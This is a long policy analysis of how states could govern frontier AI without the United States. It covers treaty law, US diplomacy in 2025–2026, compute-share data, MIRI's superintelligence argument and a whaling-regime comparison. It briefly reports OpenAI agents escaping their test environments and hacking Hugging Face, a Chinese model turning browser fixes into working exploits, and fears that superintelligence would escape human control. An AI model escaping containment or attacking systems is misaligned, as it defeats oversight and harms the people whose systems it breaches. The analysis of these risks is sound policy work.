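# Governing frontier AI when the United States, home of its leading developers, stays outside the agreement

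## What it means for a state to stay outside an international regime

An international regime is a set of rules that states have agreed on for one subject, such as whaling, shipping or gases that damage the ozone layer, together with the bodies that administer those rules. Most regimes rest on a treaty. A state that accepts the treaty's obligations is a party to it, and every other state is a non-party. A state's absence often makes little difference. For example, a landlocked country with no whaling fleet can stay out of a whaling treaty without affecting whales. Absence matters a lot when the state is a producer state, one on whose territory much of the governed activity takes place. A producer state that refuses a regime's limits, whether by never joining, by lodging an objection or by leaving, is a holdout.

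No international regime yet governs frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but the United States is already a holdout. Most of the leading companies that build such models are American, as is most of the computing power they use, and since early 2025 the US government has spoken against one proposal after another for international rules. Many other governments want such rules. The law is the starting point for what they can achieve without American consent, though the outcome depends largely on power and money.

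### The consent rule and what it leaves open

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that has not consented to it. Article 35 adds that an outside state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend it and that state accepts in writing. The United States signed the Convention in 1970 but never ratified it. This makes no practical difference, because the consent rule is far older than the Convention and belongs to customary international law, which grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it.

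Custom is also the main way a treaty rule can bind a state that never agreed to it. Article 38 leaves open the possibility that a rule becomes custom, and so binds non-parties, if enough states follow it as a matter of legal duty. The test set by the International Court of Justice in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969) is strict. The practice has to be extensive and nearly uniform, and it has to include the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For frontier AI, no state fits that description better than the United States. A state is also not bound if it objects openly and consistently while the rule is forming. American speeches against AI governance therefore make it very hard to argue later that the United States silently accepted a rule, whether or not the speakers intend that effect.

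The parties can still regulate AI within their own territory. A state can decide which AI services companies may sell to its residents and on what terms, which systems its own ministries buy, what a data centre on its soil may run, and which goods may leave its ports. It can also prosecute damage that a foreign system does inside its borders. It cannot send police or inspectors into another country without that country's permission, a limit that the Permanent Court of International Justice laid down in the *Lotus* case of 1927. A European regulator may therefore demand test results from a Californian company as a condition of selling in Europe, but it would need US permission to inspect the company's laboratory in San Francisco. Other treaties further limit what the parties can do, above all the World Trade Organization's rules against treating trading partners unequally, though those rules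 have exceptions, including for health and security.

States can use border measures to put pressure on a non-party without placing it under any duty. The European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism, for example, applies a carbon price to certain imports. It doesn't require any exporting country to price carbon, but a country's exports face a higher charge if it doesn't. Nearly everything states can do about a producer country that stays outside a regime is indirect in this way.

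### Three things "constrain" can mean

Someone who asks whether other states can constrain American AI may be asking about the US government, American companies or the danger from AI, and the answer can be different for each.

A regime legally constrains the United States only if the country consents to take on a duty. Without that consent, there is little more to find out about legal constraint.

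A company can change what it does even if its government doesn't sign an agreement. It may want to sell abroad, or it may want the rules to exist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, although the United States did not, The Next Web reported. But a company's home state, where it has its headquarters, has the most power over it and can still restrict what it does. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from its newest models, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). A foreign regulator can close its own market to a model, but it can't close other countries' markets or reopen one that Washington has closed.

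The danger itself may not fall even if every company complies. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI was still testing the models, so a rule that takes effect when a company puts a model on sale in Europe or Asia would have come too late. The danger may also fall even if the United States accepts no obligations, for instance because other countries learn of incidents sooner and protect their networks better.

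### Four ways of not taking part

Staying outside comes in several kinds, and they leave the other states with different problems.

- Absence: the state sends nobody, or nobody with instructions. The activity on its territory stays outside the rules, but the others can write those rules as they like.
- Abstention: the state attends and declines to commit. It does not sign, or it sits out the vote, and it leaves the others to get on with it.
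- Opposition: the state argues and votes against the regime and tries to talk others out of it. The regime may then lose members besides the state itself.
- Obstruction: the state uses power instead of argument. It blocks decisions in bodies that need its vote, forbids its companies to comply, or penalises governments that join.

A government can combine these approaches, skipping one forum, abstaining in another and fighting a third. Some kinds of obstruction require taking part in the negotiations. For states that want a regime, the most important distinction is between opposition and obstruction, because an opponent relies on persuasion, which other governments are free to ignore, while an obstructor makes participation harder for everyone.

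### The American record, 2025–2026

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, 61 countries, including China, India and Japan, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. The refusal was formally an abstention, and it changed nobody's obligations because the statement had no apparent means of enforcement. Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*, an openly hostile account, quotes the vice president's reason for the American refusal, that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". That September, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, as paraphrased in Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*.

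By 2026 the United States had hardened its rhetoric on AI governance, but its conduct was more mixed. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi in February, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." At the same summit the United States joined more than 80 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, in signing a declaration on AI, which shows that it did not reject every common text on the subject. MeriTalk described the declaration as non-binding, and the text emphasized voluntary measures led by industry.

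In June the United States began to circulate its own text at the second summit of Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on supply chains for chips, critical minerals and AI. The United States and 34 others signed the statement, which officials presented as a Declaration on AI Opportunity, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The statement, which Japan's foreign ministry published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is mildly worded. Its signatories "aim to champion" a regulatory environment that favours growth, and they plan to cooperate on energy, minerals and semiconductors. Nothing in it forbids them to join an international regime. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau went further in his speech. He wanted to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" in the United Nations and in a rival organisation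 that China is setting up, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

This was full opposition, since it tried to recruit other states, but it seems to have won little loyalty on the point at issue. The National listed Norway, Finland, Australia, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the members of Pax Silica, and within three months leaders or ministers of all eight had signed an appeal for international control of frontier AI. Some may have joined for reasons unrelated to regulatory philosophy. Speakers at a closed discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that many signatories wanted reassurance about continued access to American models.

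The United States still took part in UN discussions of AI. In July, the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, with all 193 member states invited. A White House adviser spoke there about adoption and economic growth. On September 22, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported. Kratsios returned to the Security Council the next day. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to build a "new global governance structure" around it. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", a line the Center on International Cooperation highlighted.

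Trump returned to the subject on 19 November, speaking to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Shenzhen. In Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026), he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", while Bloomberg's report has "robust" instead of "globalist". "Robust regulation" would include strict American laws, whereas "globalist regulation" means rules from abroad. "Globalist" fits better with the September speech and with Trump's remark in Shenzhen that AI has "some bad elements" which need careful management, but the reports alone don't settle which word he used. The end of the sentence, "we won't allow that to happen, frankly", matters more than the adjective. Trump was restating a refusal if "that" means regulation of American companies, but announcing obstruction if it means other countries building a regime among themselves. On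 the diplomatic record alone, "opposition" fairly describes the American position at the end of 2026.

### Washington's reasons

The most important reason for staying outside is competition with China. Trump has repeatedly warned that wide-reaching international governance could hold the United States back in that race, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The worry is serious because a limit on frontier AI slows down whoever obeys it. Courts, journalists and talkative employees would probably expose a breach by an American company, but outsiders would have a much harder time checking a Chinese laboratory. An agreement without reliable verification might therefore hold back only one side. China's signatures in Paris and New Delhi prove little, because neither document obliged it to do anything. At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador asked that every country be free to choose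 its AI technology and urged the promotion of open-source models, according to ABC News, but he did not offer a cap on development.

This argument is a good reason to refuse limits that nobody can check, but a weaker reason to refuse talks on how to check them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for such talks at the same Council meeting.

Kratsios gave further reasons in New Delhi that do not depend on China. He said that governance "must be local" because different peoples have different needs, and that centralised control in the name of safety could serve tyranny. He also warned that fear could hold back AI as, in his account, it held back nuclear power for decades, leaving a source of abundance unrealised. Finally, he argued that a focus on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents", because large firms can afford to comply and small ones can't. This last point has some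 support, since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest incumbents, were the ones asking for safeguards as guests at the Security Council. That doesn't prove a motive, because executives who sincerely feared their own technology would say the same things.

The United States also wants the world to buy its AI technology, which gives it an obvious commercial reason to prefer that the buyers not set the conditions. By Kratsios's figures, a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, and more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. Much of his speech was a sales pitch for American chips, models and financing.

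The administration's quarrel is over who decides, not over state control as such. The June order against Anthropic was about as blunt as government intervention gets. That month Trump also signed an executive order under which developers may voluntarily give federal agencies up to 30 days of access to a model before its release, though the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, spoke at its June summit of a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, The National reported.

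### The channel with China

Chinese president Xi Jinping began a state visit to the United States on 23 September 2026, the same day that Kratsios warned the Security Council against global governance. By the end of that week, the two governments had agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced. The White House, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used nearly the same words but called AI "Super Intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

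The summit closed without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings of serious incidents with its models, but public statements leave open who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). This is a thin arrangement, because a hotline that neither side has to use does not limit what either side does.

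*U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them. Advocates of an international regime want to address very nearly the same subjects. So the United States does take part in international work on AI safety, but selectively. It works with its main rival on shared dangers, without a third party that could judge its conduct. Washington will apparently agree to incident warnings, which gives other governments a place to start. It is equally possible that the two dominant AI powers will settle such matters between themselves and only inform other governments afterwards.

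### What other states want

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), issued two days before the Security Council met, is the fullest answer so far from the rest of the world. In this joint initiative with Norway, leaders or ministers of 20 states and the president of the European Commission say companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, make verification possible, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

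The signatories include Canada, Germany, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Türkiye and Bahrain. More important are the countries that did not sign, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, identified as the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. These six did not all stay out for the same reason. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that same week that he hoped to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency, and France convened the Security Council meeting at which its foreign minister called for international regulation. By the distinctions above, Britain and France abstained from one particular text.

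As a plan for a regime, the Call is modest. It uses the word "explore", which commits nobody to build anything. It describes testing as mandatory but names no law that would require it, and it sets no capability threshold. It also has no provisions for non-parties, whether on trade, market access or what should happen if the country with the most capable models stays away. The vagueness may be deliberate, so that more leaders could sign, and the statement remains open to others.

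Two months later, in late November, the Second Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The vote might seem to set the world against Washington, or at least the developing world against the West. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, takes the second view.

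Russia's draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI in development, and support the UN's existing scientific panel and global dialogue. It contained no limits on frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had properly begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Japan, Switzerland and Norway also voted against the draft. Norway's prime minister heads the list of signatories of the Call for Control, so countries could plainly oppose this draft and still support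 governing AI.

The votes in favour and the abstentions were just as mixed. Mexico voted in favour but asked for the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue to be respected. Zambia abstained because the poorest countries had no secured funding to attend the next round of the dialogue. The United States was isolated on a different vote in the same committee session, when a draft on trade and development passed by 134 votes to three, with only Argentina and Israel joining it in opposition.

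## How much of frontier AI an agreement without the United States would cover

How much an agreement can do about frontier AI depends more on its coverage, the share of the governed activity that falls under its rules, than on how many states support it. United Nations votes count every state once, whether or not it has an AI data centre. Coverage can be measured by the location of AI chips, the ownership of those chips, or the home states of developers, and the result varies greatly depending on which measure is used.

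### Counting chips, owners and developers

Location matters most to a government that wants to inspect hardware or switch it off, because its officials can enter buildings only on its own soil. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large clusters of AI chips, put about 75% of their total computing performance in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives the same shares for May 2025. An agreement joined by every state except the United States would cover about 25% of this computing performance, or about 10% if China stayed out too.

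The newest figures give the coalition a slightly larger share. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported an estimate from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. An agreement among all other countries would therefore cover 28%, or 18% without China. Comparing that 18% with the earlier estimate of 10% without China doesn't show how much the share grew in the year and a half between them, because the earlier estimate adds up clusters that researchers could identify and the new one tracks shipments.

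China's computing power is hard to measure. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data on Chinese clusters as lower-bound estimates because much of the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s worldwide by then, so even the highest estimate is about 8% of the total, and the United States would still have a majority.

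Ownership gives a similar picture. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google alone with about a quarter of the total and all Chinese companies together with just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. The remaining 24% or so includes compute owned by other American companies, such as xAI, so the rest of the world holds less than that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that it is fairly common for the large American companies to build abroad, so American-owned chips can be subject to another government's laws.

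Most of this hardware probably doesn't serve frontier AI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. These estimates are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five together probably use less than half of the world total. The rest runs things like advertising systems, smaller models and other companies' cloud services. All five developers belong to American companies, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which gives Britain some power over it. A coalition could therefore hold a quarter of the world's chips and still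 have almost no frontier developer under its rules.

Counting models instead of chips gives either the worst result for the coalition or one of the best, depending on which models qualify. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023, as measured by an index that combines many capability tests. By that count, coverage without the United States is zero. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts "notable" models, a looser category, and lists 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from four other places. Countries other than the United States account for about 44% of that total. But a model can qualify as notable by being widely cited, and the report assigns countries by the authors' institutions, so one model can count twice. The report also finds 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than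 ten times as many as in any other country, but this is a poor measure of AI because it ignores the size of the data centres.

Rules about use, by contrast, could cover most users of the leading American platforms. By Kratsios's figures, over three quarters of them live outside the United States, and a condition on sales could in principle apply to all those abroad.

| What is counted | United States | China | All states except the US | Without China too |
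|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of known clusters, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 25% | 10% |
| Destination of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 28% | 18% |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% | at most 29% | at most 24% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 models | 30 models | about 44% | about 10% |
| Frontier models since 2023 | all | none | 0% | 0% |
| Users of leading American platforms | under 25% | unknown | over 75% | unknown |

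These shares could soon be out of date. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so where companies build next matters more than the location of existing capacity.

### How far behind Chinese models are

An agreement without the United States would cover no frontier models on any given day, but other countries don't stay far behind. In Epoch AI's comparison, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Many of the best Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained model's parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, all the open models that attract attention now come from China, whereas Meta's used to dominate.

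How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind on Epoch AI's general index, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of roughly four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. The longer figure is probably more accurate, since a developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not.

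Some observers think the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", a view that State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* attributes to Stanford's index. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it ranked third on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. American models therefore still led, and the dispute is about a gap of months.

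The United States' lead of a few months over China matters a lot if the aim is to stop anyone from being first to build something dangerous. It matters much less if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability out of general circulation, because a capability that appears in an American model in January may be available in a freely downloadable Chinese model by autumn. An agreement that included China but not the United States would cover the country that produces most of these downloadable models. An agreement without either country would miss both the first appearance of a capability and its spread.

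### Cumulative harm and threshold harm

The value of 28% coverage depends on how the harm comes about. Cumulative harm grows with the total amount of an activity, wherever it takes place. Damage to the ozone layer is the standard example. A country that stops emitting the gases responsible reduces the damage even if others carry on. If the parties account for a share *c* of the activity and cut their part by a fraction *r*, the total falls by *c* × *r*, minus any activity that moves outside the agreement. With 28% coverage and a cut of one half, the total falls by 14% if no activity moves, a small reduction that grows as more parties join.

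Threshold harm happens in full as soon as any one actor goes too far. Partial coverage can help against this kind of harm too, by making it less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If an agreement removes the risk from one of the six, the chance falls to about 41%.

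Making some developers safe does little to reduce the total risk when a developer outside the agreement is nearly certain to cause the harm. If one uncovered developer has a 90% chance of causing it, eliminating the risk from a second developer with a 10% chance lowers the total only from 91% to 90%. This calculation also assumes that the two risks are independent, which overstates the benefit if all developers use much the same methods and would fail for the same reason. In that case, the outcome depends on who reaches the dangerous capability first, and at present that would almost certainly be an American company.

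### MIRI's argument that one non-party is enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, thinks that superintelligence is a threshold harm of the worst kind. Its researchers use the word for AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The MIRI Technical Governance Team writes that a single reckless project in a non-party state could "nullify the caution and sacrifice of all party states". The argument needs four premises:

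1. Superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably escape human control and could kill everyone.
2. The damage would be worldwide and permanent, so it makes no difference who built the system or where.
3. A developer outside the agreement is able to build it and will keep trying while the parties hold back.
4. Nothing the parties do will stop that developer or protect people from the result.

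If all four hold, the parties give up the benefits of advanced AI and get nothing in return.

Experts disagree most about the first premise. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), does not offer a full proof of it. It cites many experts' estimates of around a 10% chance of extinction from AI, and a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. Most of the argument holds even for a reader who accepts only the 10% figure, since few governments would knowingly run such a risk. The second premise is true almost by definition, because the draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

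The third premise fits the United States better than the countries MIRI mostly worries about, which are behind but could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a US–China agreement without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next country caught up. The United States wouldn't have to catch up with anyone, so if it stayed out and every other country paused, the first superintelligence might arrive no later than it would have without the pause.

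The United States could accept limits later if China showed restraint that Americans could verify, since competition with China is Washington's main reason for refusing them. But Chinese restraint might equally persuade American companies that they had a longer lead. The diplomatic record so far does not show which is more likely.

MIRI rejects the fourth premise for the agreement it proposes. Its Technical Governance Team calls partial adoption "not a deal-breaker", because the coalition would be strong enough to stop outsiders. Under the draft, parties ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They keep every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in monitored facilities. Non-parties get no chips or chipmaking equipment. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, provides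 for sanctions and visa bans against a state that tries to build superintelligence anyway. As a last resort, it provides for sabotage or military action against that state's hardware.

That coalition includes the United States. The draft by Scher and colleagues makes the United States and China the only initial members of its governing council, each with a veto. Without the United States, most of the draft's mechanisms would not work. By the end of 2025, the five big American developers were using around 380,000 times as much compute as the draft would allow in an unmonitored cluster, and no coalition is going to bomb American data centres. Denying chips to the United States is a more plausible idea, because foreign companies control some of the equipment that chipmakers need, but it would be very different from denying them to a small country with few chips of its own.

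The agreement would also struggle to keep its members. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers when a state could fairly leave a treaty that caps AI training. One likely ground is that a non-signatory has gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories. Finke assumes that all NATO members and China have signed, so this would be a future emergency. Without the United States, members would have this ground for leaving from the day the treaty took effect.

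MIRI's reasoning is a strong argument against an agreement without the United States if the goal is to stop anyone from building superintelligence. But even on MIRI's most pessimistic assumptions, the argument applies only to agreements with that goal.

### What partial coverage can still do

Most of the AI harms that worry governments, such as fraud, discriminatory hiring and bad medical advice, occur where people use the system, unlike the harms of superintelligence. A country that prevents half of these cases at home has half as many, regardless of what happens in the United States. For these harms, the relevant measure of coverage is the share of users, and a coalition without the United States is strongest on that measure.

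Cyberattacks fall between the two kinds of harm. Each attack adds to the damage, so preventing some of them helps, but one open-weight release can equip every attacker at once, and nobody can recall it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. The model did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. It did so without being the most capable model in the world, and rules that covered Chinese developers but no American ones could have applied to it.

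Nuclear weapons, which MIRI's draft also mentions, are a useful comparison. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it, yet the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been. Partial coverage was worth having because each additional nuclear state made war more likely without making it certain. MIRI replies that a single superintelligence would be as bad as a mass nuclear exchange, so the disagreement again depends on the first premise.

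Shared testing has value at almost any level of coverage. After one government pays for a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, twenty others can use it at little extra cost. They don't need Washington's permission to test a model that its developer sells in their market or publishes for download. According to Stanford HAI, developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models in 2025 through an interface that outside programs can query. But they withheld the training code for 80 of the 95, so outside testers can see what a model does but usually can't see how it came to do it.

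The lag between American and Chinese models makes such tests more useful. If testers find that a new American model can break into a certain kind of network, they can expect an open-weight model to do the same within a year. That leaves several months to fix the networks. A government that refused to study American models because it couldn't control them would lose this warning.

Incident reporting also benefits from each state that joins, because each adds the incidents its own companies and ministries have suffered, whether or not the United States contributes. The Firefox attacks exploited the delay between a fix being published and being installed, and a prompt warning helps whoever receives it install the fix sooner. But a scheme without American participation would miss trouble inside American laboratories. When OpenAI's agents escaped from their testing environments in July 2026, the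 people best placed to raise the alarm early worked at an American company under American law. Other governments would have had to wait for OpenAI or a victim to tell them.

### Whether AI work would move

Restricting an activity inside a regime can also cause it to grow outside, which is called leakage. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes several ways this could happen: companies could place their research in countries that don't monitor it, researchers could emigrate, and firms outside the regime could undercut those that pay for compliance.

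AI developers can move work abroad more easily than most industries, because they can rent computers there. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, and a start-up in Paris or Seoul can rent chips in Virginia the same way. Chinese customers already use cloud services outside China, which American export controls generally permit, as Epoch AI explains. A limit on training that applied only within the parties' borders would therefore be easy to avoid.

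But with the United States outside, little AI compute is left to leak. If every AI chip in the rest of the world moved to the United States, American compute would rise by 28/72, or about 39%, based on the October 2026 shares. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace the American stock grows by 39% in about four months anyway. Even leakage on this unrealistic scale would bring the danger forward only slightly.

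It would hurt the parties far more, because they would lose investment, tax revenue and skilled people. Their companies would have good reason to lobby against joining. MIRI's researchers expect this and add that reluctance could spread from one country's firms to the next. For a mid-sized economy that hopes to attract data centres, the prospect of losing them may matter more than any estimate of global risk.

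Evidence on how much would move is mixed. Spare capacity is scarce, and rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. New capacity takes time to build. Finke cites about four months as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and twelve months as the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site. The number of AI specialists moving to the United States each year has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI.

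Companies are, however, also planning a good deal of construction outside the United States. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, though some may never be built. The largest is a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 plans to run with American partners. OpenAI is to use part of it. The Emirates joined the call for international control of frontier AI in September 2026, and as host could set conditions for what runs on the site. If they did, they could lose the later phases to a country that sets none.

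How much AI development would move outside the agreement depends on the kind of rule. A developer can avoid a limit on training by renting chips in a country that hasn't joined, but it would still have to meet any conditions on sales to customers in member countries.

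## Whaling: producer states that objected, left or never joined

Producer states have refused the international rules on whaling in different ways. Norway lodged an objection, Iceland left and rejoined on its own terms, Japan used a research exemption before leaving, and several other countries hunted whales in the 1970s without ever having joined. Fifteen governments signed the underlying treaty in Washington in December 1946, and the United States published it as the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1948) once it was in force. The harm from whaling grows with each whale killed, so a limit that binds only some countries can still save whales.

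### The right to object

The treaty's limits, such as which species whalers may hunt and how many, are in a binding annex called the Schedule. The International Whaling Commission, which the treaty created, can amend the Schedule by a three-fourths majority. Resolutions, which only recommend, need a simple majority (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024*, 2024). A three-fourths majority can therefore tighten the rules without negotiating a new treaty. In exchange, Article V lets any member opt out of an amendment.

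The International Whaling Commission's *The Convention* describes the objection procedure. An amendment takes effect 90 days after the Commission notifies the members, unless one of them objects within that time. An objection delays the amendment for everyone by at least another 90 days, which gives other members time to decide whether to accept a limit that a competitor has refused. The amendment then binds every member except the objectors, each of which stays exempt until it withdraws its objection. A member can object without having voted against the amendment, and it keeps its seat and vote.

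Members began to use this right almost at once. Records at the University of Oregon show that France objected in 1949 to an amendment about whaling off Madagascar, West Africa and Australia. A more damaging case came in the 1973–74 season, when the Commission set an Antarctic quota of 5,000 minke whales, a small species. Japan and the Soviet Union objected, which legally exempted them from the quota, and each announced that it would take 4,000. *Not Saving the Whales* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975) reports that the Soviet fleet caught 4,000 and the Japanese fleet 3,713, together about 50% over the quota.

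An objection clause weakens a treaty because the states with the most to lose from a limit are the most likely to object to it. But without the clause, whaling states might never have joined the Commission, or might have left sooner. Norway has stayed in and can drop its objection at any time. A frontier AI treaty with a similar clause would be easier for the United States to sign, but it wouldn't limit American developers until the US government accepted the limits.

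### Norway, Iceland and Japan under the moratorium

In 1982 the Commission voted by 25 to seven to set all commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, though Peru soon withdrew its objection. This moratorium is still in force.

The figures below come from the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*. They include whales that countries took commercially or under research permits and leave out subsistence hunts by indigenous communities. Each column includes the Antarctic season that began in that year.

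| Country | 1986 | 1991 | 2005 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 3,028 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 2,769 | 288 | 1,243 | 270 |
| Norway | 379 | 0 | 639 | 581 |
| Iceland | 116 | 0 | 39 | 148 |
| South Korea | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6,361 | 288 | 1,921 | 999 |

Before the moratorium, Norway killed about 2,000 minke whales a year, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. It hunted commercially under its objection in 1986 and 1987, then stopped and took fewer than 100 whales a year for research over the next five years. In 1993 it resumed commercial hunting, which it could do without anyone's permission because its objection still stood. Catches peaked at 736 in 2014. In 2026 Norwegian whalers caught 418, about a quarter of the 1,641 their government allowed, according to Ekolist.cz's *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků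 malých* (2026).

Iceland did not object in time, so the moratorium bound it. It went on whaling for four years under Article VIII of the convention, which lets a government license its nationals to kill whales for scientific research. It left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation, a statement by which a joining state exempts itself from a particular rule. This gave Iceland the exemption it had failed to claim in 1982. Some members disputed the reservation, but the alternative was to leave Iceland outside the Commission and bound by none of its rules. Iceland resumed commercial hunting in 2006, and its catch reached 208 whales in 2010.

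Iceland's catches have since been irregular. South China Morning Post's *Iceland resumes whale hunt amid protest* (2026) reported a new hunt in June 2026. All Things Nordic's *Iceland Moves to End Commercial Whaling* (2026) reported that by September the government was planning a bill to ban commercial whaling permanently, but parliament had not yet approved it.

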